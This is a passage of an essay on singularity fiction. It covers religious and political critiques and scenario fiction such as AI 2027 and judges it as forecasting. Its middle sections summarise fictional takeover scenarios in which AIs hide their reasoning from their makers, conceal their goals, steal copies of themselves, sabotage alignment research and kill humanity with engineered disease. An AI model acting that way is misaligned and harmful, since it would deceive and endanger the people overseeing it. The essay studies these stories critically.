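A reader in the discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, as saying that people who predict a utopian future always expect it before they die. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, was born in 1948 and expects it in 2045, when he would be 97. Vinge fits this pattern less well. He would have been 86 at the end of the period he predicted for it, and he thought the event might wipe out the human race.

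The ideas of a chosen group and an end to death come more from enthusiasts than from novels. Silicon Valley Watcher's *Is the Singularity the elite geeks version of the Rapture* compares the people around Singularity University, a Californian institution that Kurzweil helped found, to the few saved in the Rapture. Some of Google's earliest employees had given the university $100,000 each. Kurzweil intended to live for hundreds of years and to bring back the dead, including his father. In a post relayed in Futurismic's *Singularity linkage*, Stross traces such hopes to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who believed that people had a duty to resurrect their ancestors by scientific means.

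The fiction seldom reserves salvation for a chosen group. Prime Intellect makes everyone immortal whether they like it or not, Celestia takes any human who says yes, and Skynet saves no one. The comparison therefore suits Kurzweil much better than it suits most stories about people who are not ready.

Popular Science makes a more serious charge: writers have a habit of "leaving the room during the birth of machine sentience", and so ask readers to take the machine's arrival on faith. Vinge spends pages on the battle with the Mailman in *True Names* but only a few paragraphs on its origin, and in the first *Terminator* film Skynet simply "got smart". This is true of many stories, though Williams follows his computer through every step of its afternoon. Unexplained inventions are normal in fiction, and hardly anyone complains when a novelist doesn't show how a starship works. The missing explanation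 becomes a fault when somebody offers the story as evidence that the machine is coming.

Part of the magazine's case is out of date. The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam told it that engineers were only building better specialised systems, because the program that won at *Jeopardy!* couldn't play chess. A single system can now do very different kinds of work. Claude can write a sonnet and, by Anthropic's own estimate, already leads part of the company's AI research.

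### Awe

The fourth likeness, a power beyond judgment, has the best support in the stories. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), an article in the religion-and-science journal *Zygon*, uses the German theologian Rudolf Otto's term *numinous* for the part of holiness that goes beyond goodness or anything else we can reason about. It is a feeling of awe before something overpowering and wholly unlike ourselves. C. S. Lewis explained it by asking readers to imagine hearing that there is a tiger in the next room, and then that there is a mighty spirit in the room. We would be afraid of the tiger hurting us, but the spirit would make us feel small and inclined to think that right and wrong don't apply to it.

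Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954) tells such a story in about 250 words. Engineers link the computers of ninety-six billion planets and ask the combined machine whether there is a God. It replies, "Yes, now there is a God." When one engineer jumps for the switch, a bolt of lightning kills him and fuses the switch shut. Hipple expects the witnesses would soon try to please the machine.

In the *Star Trek* episode "The Apple" (1967), healthy, ageless villagers feed and revere Vaal, a computer that controls the weather on their planet. Captain Kirk destroys it and tells them that they will enjoy being free. Hipple finds the same pattern throughout the series, whether the ruler is a real god, a computer or a very old alien. For practical purposes, a god is any will that people can't dispute, and people who meet one submit unless Kirk intervenes. In Hipple's view, Colossus differs mainly because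 there is no one like Kirk to stop it.

Hipple is describing a weakness in people rather than a property of machines. This adds to the "not ready" premise, because a society with plenty of warning could still be unready if it would rather worship the machine than govern it. His evidence from outside fiction is weaker. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a person's statements back into questions, and people who knew it was a program still insisted that it understood them. They took it for a sympathetic listener, but that is very different from taking it for a god. Hipple also mentions Way of the Future, a church founded in 2017 for the worship of AI, but one church doesn't show what most people would do.

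### A jury instead of a judgment

Stross and Cory Doctorow took MacLeod's joke as the title of their comic novel *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012), made by joining two novellas. Most of humanity has uploaded itself into a cloud of tiny machines around the sun. Huw, a Welshman who distrusts anything more advanced than his bicycle, is one of the billion or so who stayed behind. According to BookBeat's *Rapture of the Nerds*, the cloud sometimes spams Earth with plans for disruptive technologies, and Huw volunteers for the jury that has to deal with them.

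Ordinary religion still appears in the book, but as a joke. In the second novella, a colony of ants has taken over the Atlantic coast of the United States. *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* (2004), a note introducing that novella, explains that the local "God-botherers" see the ants as further proof that the end of the world is near. Singler studies this kind of parody in *Left Behind*. She argues that in some singularity stories religion is like an organ humanity no longer needs, kept to warn readers about dangers they still face.

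In a discussion with readers, Doctorow called the attitude of *The Rapture of the Nerds* "measured ambivalence". Stross described himself as "a skeptic, not a hater" and said that uploading to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool" if it happened. The book also has a funny and clever answer to the Rapture: nobody gets a vote on the Day of Judgment, but here people who don't want the future can be called to sit on a jury and say so.

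### The machine as a market

Canavan (2015), in *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, reads "The Apple" as a story about economics. Vaal feeds everybody and plans everything, so it resembles an American's idea of the Soviet Union. (A Russian crew member claims that the Garden of Eden was just outside Moscow.) Kirk gives the villagers free enterprise instead. But Canavan points out that Vaal could equally represent the free market, which no individual controls and whose decisions we are supposed to accept even when we think them unjust.

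The comparison is older than the word "singularity". In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines manage the world's economy. They seem to be making small mistakes but are quietly removing anyone who might threaten their control. When the head of the world government protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future, the robot expert Susan Calvin answers, "It never had any, really". She argues that people had always been at the mercy of economic forces they didn't understand, and that the Machines now understand those forces.

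Canavan finds the idea at its most literal in *Accelerando*, where the decisive event is that corporations, rather than computers, become self-aware. Stross made a similar claim about the present in a 2010 blog post, "Invaders from Mars", which Canavan quotes. He wrote that corporations can live for ever, seek to grow and avoid harm to themselves, and that people now live in a global state arranged for "non-human entities with non-human goals". The economist Glen Weyl went further in a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems.

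These comparisons work well for loss of control. In the "flash crashes" that Canavan describes, trading programs reacted to one another and sent stock markets down within minutes, though no person decided that they should. The comparisons work less well for strong superhumanity. A corporation consists largely of people, who can strike, resign, or explain its plans to a court, and a government can break it up. Courts and governments have no such power over the Blight. If we call every large organisation a superintelligence, we also have no word left for a mind that could manage without people.

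Canavan sees a practical use in turning the market into a character. When economists treat the market's results as a law of nature, like gravity, objecting to them seems pointless. But a character can be an enemy or a friend, so readers start to wonder whether people could bargain with it or change its purpose. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *2312* (2012), people still make the most important decision. They argue fiercely over what the solar system should produce, and quantum computers then work out the year's plan in less than a second, which no human mind could do.

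### Who gains from the prophecy

The second political criticism concerns those who tell the story. In December 2025 the magazine *Noema* published the best-developed version, by James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork. O’Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, begins from the fact that the people who warn most loudly about superintelligence are often building it. He thinks this helps them in several ways:

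- A company that is building humanity's last invention can raise enormous sums without showing a steady profit.
- A company that alone understands the danger can present itself as the only safe guardian.
- If a rival may get there first, going faster looks like the responsible choice.
- While governments prepare for a future machine, they pay less attention to warehouse workers whom software already times and dismisses.

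O'Sullivan mainly objects to claims of inevitability. When executives say that nobody can stop progress, he takes them to mean "you can't stop us". He notes that since the middle of the last century, people have been promising human-level AI within about twenty years. A date that close can attract investment, but it is far enough away that nobody has to answer for it yet. The prediction can also help make itself true, because money and researchers go to the technologies that everyone expects to succeed.

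He is persuasive about the incentives, but he goes too far in saying that the race rules out any genuine pause, since OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. Still, the company itself chose to pause, which fits his complaint that a few firms decide for everybody.

People can also share his political worry without doubting that human-level AI is possible. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes that possibility seriously. He argues that fear of malicious superintelligence and killer robots has drawn attention away from the danger that obedient machines will concentrate the world economy in a few hands and break democratic institutions. The old woman in Herbert's *Dune* gives a similar warning.

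### Prediction or prophecy?

None of this shows that the singularity won't happen. A hydrologist who warns of a great flood isn't making a religious claim just because many religions have a story about one. She differs from Camping in how she reached her conclusion and what would change her mind. Hughes observes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that before the Enlightenment, people could express a longing to transform the human body only through religion, magic and spiritual practice. The same is true of the wish to cure the sick, which doesn't make vaccines any less effective.

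An argument from motive has the same limit. A drug company gains from warning about a disease whether or not the disease is spreading. Its interest is a good reason to ask for independent evidence, but we can't infer from it whether the disease is spreading.

Believers sometimes offer a weaker defence. Singularity Utopia, a pseudonymous enthusiast, replies in *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (2011) that the singularity is the opposite of religion because it relies on human skill rather than supernatural powers. This answers the charge of superstition but doesn't help Vinge, who expected people to create something they could not control.

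The philosopher Karl Popper offered a better way to sort these claims. He distinguished *technological prediction* from *prophecy*. An engineer who says that a shelter needs buttresses on its north side if it is to survive a typhoon is making a technological prediction, because she tells people what they can do. Someone who says that a typhoon is coming is making a prophecy in Popper's sense. Such a forecast can be sound and useful for storms, but Popper thought it impossible for history as a whole:

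1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. We can't predict by rational methods what people will discover, because then we would already know it.
3. We therefore can't predict the future course of history.

Mark Silcox applies this to Vinge's idea in *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*. He places the singularity on the border between the two kinds of claim, because its supporters see it both as something human ingenuity will build and as proof that human reason has permanent limits. After looking at Banks's novels and a story by Bruce Sterling, he concludes that imagining life beside superior machines should make us even more doubtful than Popper was about how well people can understand their own history.

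Popper's argument is a strong objection to unconditional predictions of what superhuman minds will want or when they will come, but it doesn't apply to conditional claims. "The Singularity will come by 2045" is a prophecy, while "If machines take over the work of AI research, progress will speed up unless each discovery gets harder" is a technological prediction that people can test and act on. Good and Vinge made both kinds of claim, often on the same page.

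### The doubts of Stross and Vinge

Stross, whose *Accelerando* is probably the best-known novel about living through a singularity, no longer finds the idea useful. *The 21st century*, his list of questions and answers about the future, dismisses both the singularity and space colonisation with "Forget it." In a talk posted as *Dude you broke the future* (2018), he described the singularity as a reheated Christian heresy and, as an atheist, rejected it as an explanation of what is happening to us. He proposed looking for a better explanation in history, which MacLeod calls the secret weapon of science fiction.

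Stross's complaint about heresy has the same weakness as the slogan, since an idea can have religious origins and still be true. His other complaint is stronger, because an explanation of the present should help us understand it, and a novelist who sees corporations gaining power over people's lives doesn't need a future machine to explain that.

Vinge never renounced the idea, but he held it more loosely than a prophet would. In 1993 he said what would prove him wrong, and in 2007 he gave a whole talk on the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. His 1993 essay began by stating that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but in a 2012 lecture at Singularity University, which Hipple quotes, he said only that he believed it was possible in the fairly near future. He also spoke there of the Singularity's effect on novelists "whether or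 not the Singularity actually happens".

### Destiny and shareholders

Treating the singularity as inevitable harms a story more than any resemblance to religion does. If the machine will arrive whatever anyone does, the characters haven't failed to prepare for it, any more than we are failing to prepare for the death of the sun. They can only find out early or late. Inevitability doesn't hurt "Answer" because the story is a joke and ends before a reader can ask who paid for the machine's wiring.

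A story with a fixed ending can still work. Oedipus can't escape his prophecy, but he and his parents bring it about through decisions that make sense to them, and an audience can follow each one. Leaving out the decisions is harder to justify in a singularity story, because a machine needs money, electricity and staff, and someone has to approve the spending.

Čapek understood this in 1920. In a passage of *R.U.R.* that Hipple quotes, a character explains that there are now so many robots that people are becoming superfluous. Universities are sending long petitions to restrict production, but the company's shareholders "won't hear of it", and governments want more robots for their armies. The audience learns that people saw the danger and warned about it, but the shareholders and governments preferred not to listen. The shareholders don't have to be wicked for this to happen, because they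 only have to keep collecting their dividends.

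## Can a singularity story serve as a forecast?

AI researchers and essayists now write singularity stories of their own, and they usually include the decisions that many novelists leave out. This kind of writing is called scenario fiction, and its authors want to forecast something or to argue for something. Readers therefore judge it partly by whether it will come true, which hardly anybody does with *R.U.R.*

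### From the Omega Team to Sable

The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a large company. The team builds an AI called Prometheus that is best at designing AI systems. They start it one morning, and by nightfall they are running its tenth version. They confine it carefully and use it to do jobs on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people earn small sums for online tasks. The profits pay for a media company whose films Prometheus makes, then for technology firms, news channels and political campaigns, until the team runs the world.

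Prometheus never escapes in this story. The public is unready because a few people keep it secret, and Tegmark uses their success to ask readers what future they want. The takeover has a business model at every stage, which makes it easier to believe than the one-day redesign.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen wrote "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) to show that a very fast takeoff needs no new science. A researcher at the fictional company MoogleBook is running a routine experiment when one of his models starts to reason about what it is. It has read much of the internet, including stories about an AI that turns the world into paperclips, and works out that it would earn an enormous reward if it were that AI. It breaks out, copies itself and destroys humanity. Gwern links many of the steps to published research papers. These papers show that researchers had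 already built many of the parts, but not that the parts would work together as they do in the story.

In three chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell the story of an AI called Sable. The company that made it, Galvanic, leaves it working on hard math problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. Sable thinks in a form that its makers can't read. It concludes that it would get more of what it wants without them, and hides this from them. Later it steals a copy of itself and acquires money and human helpers. It then releases an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for treatment, and eventually no humans are left.

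Yudkowsky and Soares predict the ending of their story, but they offer the route to it only as an illustration, because a real superintelligence would find methods that they can't think of. They compare this to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

The comparison makes the ending sound more certain than it is. People know what happens to ice because they have watched it melt and have a good theory of heat, but nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything. Jeremy Williams (2026), in *Book review*, objects to this confidence. The book's argument assumes that a superintelligence would want the whole earth for itself, and he doubts that it would so obviously share the appetites of American capitalism.

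### *AI 2027*

The most detailed of these scenarios, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, once worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024, and Thomas Larsen joined about six months later. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland described these roles in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

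The team extrapolated trends, played war games and collected comments from experts. When Kokotajlo and Lifland posted the result, they called themselves "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Through 2025 and 2026, AI systems improve, especially at writing software. By early 2026 they make AI software progress 1.5 times as fast as people would alone.
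2. In early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has almost automated coding. China steals its model and is soon only a few months behind.
3. Each system then speeds up the research that produces the next one, and OpenBrain gets from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.
4. The systems develop goals of their own. Staff see signs that they are sabotaging alignment research, and somebody resigns and leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*.
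5. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AIs build successors that share their goals, and by 2028 robots are building more robots. The United States and China agree to hand power to AIs that both sides trust, but the AIs on both sides are misaligned. The AIs wait until they can survive without people, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

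In the other ending, OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building its systems. This works, although the researchers never have enough time to be sure that it has. The authors thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they wrote the hopeful one partly to avoid seeming more confident than they were. They also tried to write an ending in which people took much longer to solve the problem, but they couldn't make the international politics believable.

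The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed all this as a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report. It is obviously fiction, but the important question is whether we can learn anything about the future from fiction of this kind.

### Why detail persuades

Eighteen years before Sable, Yudkowsky complained in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people who heard about dangerous AI would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were cases from history. An author chooses every event in a story, so we can't learn from it how often such events happen. He added that even the most careful writer can't do a proper analysis in a story, because stories don't use probability distributions. As an example of one that did, he invented a space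 hero who carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent, and a shimmering black discus with 45 per cent.

A fiction writer has to choose specific details, which make a scene more vivid but less likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people often judge a more detailed description to be more probable. In their most famous experiment, they described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a student she cared about discrimination and marched against nuclear power. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85 per cent, but it can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

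Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That misreading can't explain the results of another experiment by the same researchers, which is also much closer to scenario fiction. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same diplomatic break. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together.

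The analysts rated the longer story more than three times as likely as the shorter one, even though the shorter one comes true whenever the longer one does. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, and an event is easier to imagine when it has a reason.

In a scenario the effect builds up with every step. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

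0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (ten times) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A singularity story can seem plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. If it has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance.

To write *AI 2027*, the team had to choose what the misaligned AIs would want. Lifland, who co-wrote it, recalled that they gave their choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The complete story can't be more likely than that one detail. He told AXRP that they had tried to get the important points right and knew that many of the details they filled in were unlikely.

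This arithmetic applies to the route, not the ending. If a catastrophe could happen in ten mutually exclusive ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, each story is unlikely but the catastrophe has a 50 per cent chance. Yudkowsky can therefore tell the story of Sable without breaking his own rule, as long as nobody counts it as evidence. The case for the ending has to come from the rest of the book, and that argument also has several steps.

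Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this error less often when they count cases instead of estimating percentages. When asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had heart attacks, 65 per cent of people gave a higher figure for the second. When asked how many of the 100 men fitted each description, only 25 per cent did. A reader of *AI 2027* can likewise ask in how many of a hundred futures China would steal the model, and in how many of those a committee would then vote to carry on.

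### What a concrete story is good for

Lifland wrote a scenario because people kept saying that AI might take over but didn't work out what this would look like. A general warning is more likely to be true than a detailed scenario, but it gives readers very little to correct. A writer who has to say what happens in a particular month must decide who has the best model, how far behind the next company is, and who is allowed to stop the work, and readers can disagree with any of these decisions.

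The hopeful ending of "AI 2027" depends on OpenBrain having a few months to spare. Early on, "AI 2027" puts the company's rivals three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project later reviewed its own story and estimated that the gap between leading American companies was zero to two months. That estimate casts doubt on the lead that the hopeful ending requires.

People also have to make decisions that depend on the future, even without a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a reply to a pseudonymous critic of the calculations behind the scenario, mentions someone deciding whether to go to law school. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a whole career, so it is a worse choice if machines are about to do most of the work. Having to make such decisions is a good reason to guess, but it doesn't make any particular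 guess more trustworthy.

A story that dates its events can also build or damage its author's track record. Dan Luu's *Futurist predictions* points out that hardly anyone who makes predictions decades ahead has one. Kokotajlo had one because he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year account of the next five years, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* claims that he got nearly everything right, then lists some misses. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022 rather than mid-2024, an AI beat people at the board game *Diplomacy* about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected didn't happen. Alexander, who wrote that post, was also a co-author of AI 2027, so he had an interest in praising Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

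### The grades

In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. Some of the results are easy to check:

| What the scenario predicted | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
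| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| Its value reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October |
| Personal-assistant agents struggle to attract users | They did |

The team estimated that overall progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In the story, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence takes all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those figures become about 32 and 51 months, so the advance would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the advance to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

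The figure depends a good deal on the method of averaging. Weighting all fifteen predictions equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, and most of those were nearly right. The team thought equal weighting counted computing power too heavily, so it averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gives between 58 and 66 per cent.

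One prediction was off partly because the team had published the wrong curve on a graph of how long a task AI systems would be able to complete. Actual progress ran at 66 per cent of the pace of that curve, but at 104 per cent of the pace of the curve the team had meant to show. The team also scored badly on its prediction of how much AI would speed up research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, the team said this was mainly because it had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the story began.

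*Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)*, by an independent reader, gave a more favourable assessment. It found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and called this a delay of about one month. The scenario was then about six months old, and about five months of its predicted progress had happened, roughly 83 per cent of the predicted pace.

These were also the easy predictions, because the first part of the story mostly continues trends that were already visible. The events that make it a singularity story don't begin until 2027. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* noted that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when machines will match people, because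 one of them thinks the scores mean less. Grading the scores would not settle that disagreement.

By August the estimate had risen. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that real events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75 as his working figure. They had also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. They acknowledged that two predictions had clearly failed. China had apparently not merged its AI projects under state direction, which it does in the story by mid-2026, and the survey they used to measure public interest in AI showed no increase.

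In November, METR published a report on Anthropic. Four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, and they estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if these estimates are right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening.

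The forecast has moved in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's best guess for the full automation of coding was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. By November, the latest update gave a unanimous forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build than an automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the probability of this at a little under 50 per cent.

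Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) explains that outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed it from the published report, saying that competitors could use it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At Google, AI systems succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI the equivalent was about 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted it in the AI systems' favour. The scenario's graph predicted that they would manage tasks of several months by now, on the scale METR uses for its tests. The scenario allowed for real work being harder than the tests, but Naam calculates that it still overestimated the length of real tasks AI could manage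 by more than a hundredfold.

METR and Naam could both be right. A laboratory that can hand thousands of nine-minute jobs to machines may move much faster, even if it can't trust those machines with a job that takes a month. But the story depends on machines that can carry out long plans by themselves, in both research and conspiracy, and Naam's evidence is more relevant to that.

### Marking older fiction

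Novelists seldom ask for grades, but James Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, awarded some anyway. He listed the main features of how companies actually built AI, and then scored older works from 0 to 5 on fifteen of them:

- **Creation:** the way the machine learns, its training data, the effect of making it bigger, repeated improvement, and human feedback.
- **Capabilities:** language, uneven competence, creative quality, research discoveries, handling of sound and pictures, and the order and pace of progress.
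- **Deployment:** how people get access to it, its use of tools, its economics, and social change.

Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010) came first, with 65 out of 100. Ana and Derek work for Blue Gamma, a company that sells "digients", childlike artificial creatures that live in a virtual world called Data Earth. The two spend years teaching and correcting the creatures. Then the company fails, Data Earth becomes obsolete, and the owners who still care about their digients can't afford to move them to a newer world. *The Everyday Life of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article in the journal *Science Fiction Studies*, treats the novella as a study of how technology and markets determine the course of these lives, and of people who sometimes act against their economic interest.

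Chiang got full marks for human feedback and economics, but only 1 for the effect of making the machine bigger. Yu's reasons are sensible, but the scores are one man's judgement, and he chose the categories after he knew how things had turned out. The totals for his top five all fit a formula in which creation counts for 40 per cent, capabilities for 35 and deployment for 25. If the three groups counted equally, Chiang would still lead these five, but William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp* would move from fifth to second. Only two points separate second place from fifth, and one extra mark for training data, for example, would add 1.6 points.

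All five leading works score 0 for research discoveries, the ability that an intelligence explosion requires. Chiang's digients don't design their successors, and they need years of patient care to become even moderately capable. So the story that best matches the last decade has no singularity, and its author doesn't expect one. This is only weak evidence against a singularity in the next decade, because Yu scored the stories on how well they fit events so far.

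Yu agrees with Ursula Le Guin that science fiction is "not predictive; it is descriptive", and he is more interested in how people might live in a given future than in whether it happens.

### Where a forecast and a story pull apart

A good forecast specifies what will happen, by when, and how likely it is, so people can tell afterwards whether it was wrong. It also covers other possibilities, and its author updates it when new evidence comes in. A good story follows one chain of events closely enough for readers to care about the people in it. *AI 2027* tries to be both, which required some awkward choices.

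When the writing of AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo's median forecast for superhuman AI was 2027. By publication, his median was later, but the story's date stayed the same. A forecaster can quickly change a single number, but Lifland told AXRP that moving the story's events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, since every scene depended on the others.

Surprises are also a problem. Suppose that some extraordinary event has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time, and his story will be calm from beginning to end. Yet over 24 months the chance of at least one such event is

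1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52.

Choosing the most likely outcome for each month therefore produces a future that is unlikely as a whole, because it is too normal. Lifland, who used the same 3 per cent as an example, thinks the team should perhaps have included more strange events. But each one would have been improbable by itself, and critics would have singled it out.

The plot also needs a clear leader. Because OpenBrain is well ahead, one committee can decide what happens to everybody, and readers can follow its vote. A story with several companies within two months of one another would be more accurate but harder to dramatise, because no single vote would settle much.

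The team's best solution was to keep most of the probabilities out of the prose. The website shows the story in one column and a panel of changing numbers beside it, with longer forecasts in supplements, so the story doesn't have to give a probability for each detail. But readers remember the story far better than the supplements, and Alexander's rewriting made it more gripping without making the events any more likely.

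In July 2026 the same team published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present it as a proposal rather than a prediction. This avoids some of the trouble with forecasting, because a plan can be worth reading even if nobody is likely to follow it. But the plan still has to work if people follow it, so *AI 2040: Plan A* needs to be right about what would happen at each step.

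*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) makes a forecast with almost no story. A sceptic wrote it after realising that gloating over the failure of *AI 2027* wouldn't count unless he had published a forecast of his own. He predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. He will need to define "scary" and "meaningful" before anyone can grade the forecast, but he can revise it without having to rewrite any scenes.

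## What have these stories done to researchers, the public and AI systems?

Singularity stories can influence readers even if their predictions are wrong. People have credited them with inspiring a field of research, blamed them for frightening the public, and recently blamed them for misbehavior in AI systems. The evidence about researchers is mostly their own recollections, and the evidence about the public is mostly surveys. Only AI systems can be trained from scratch on different texts to test what effect the stories have.

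### A library book

The clearest account of a singularity story changing somebody's life is Yudkowsky's *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), a message to an internet mailing list. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, had grown up wanting to upload himself and walk through his favourite science fiction and fantasy worlds. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read on page 47 that history would reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond our understanding. He immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

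He kept his word. Within a few months he published the essay "Staring Into the Singularity", and he later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Horgan mentions in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The institute opened in 2000 as the Singularity Institute.

Yudkowsky wrote this down within a few years of the event, before he had an institute to promote, and he gave the page number. We still can't tell what he would have done if he hadn't read the book. He already owned *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, a book about people who hope to escape death and other human limits, so he might well have found the idea elsewhere.

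The passage that changed his plans was also an argument, and he mentions no characters or scenes. He quotes it from *True Names and Other Dangers*, a collection that the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction dates to 1987, in which Vinge reprinted his stories and commented on them. Fiction may have helped mainly by putting the argument in a book that a teenager was more likely to find than the proceedings of a NASA symposium.

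The book gave him a subject, but it doesn't account for his views on what to do about it, which later reversed. At first he was sure that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's word for superhuman minds, and concluded that he would survive and become one of them. By 1998 he still expected them to be ethical, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway. He wrote that his dedication to the Singularity would hardly change whether the chance of a bad outcome was zero or 90 per cent. In 2025 he co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build superhuman AI.

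### Admirers and borrowed names

Other admirers say less about what the stories changed. The philosopher Max More was a leader of the Extropians, the group that joked about the "technorapture". In *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he recalls being fascinated by *Marooned in Realtime* in May 1989 and admiring the zones of thought when he read *A Fire Upon the Deep* in 1993. But he had co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, so neither novel can have started his interest in going beyond human limits, and that interest may be why he picked them up.

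Noahpinion's *Go read some Vernor Vinge* makes a much larger claim, that Vinge's extrapolations are the basis of nearly all later thinking about the intelligence explosion. It cites the resemblance between his two essays and the arguments that AI engineers have today. The resemblance is real, but it doesn't show that the engineers got their ideas from Vinge. They could have taken many of the same ideas from Good, whose paper appeared the year before Vinge's chimpanzee story, or they may have read neither.

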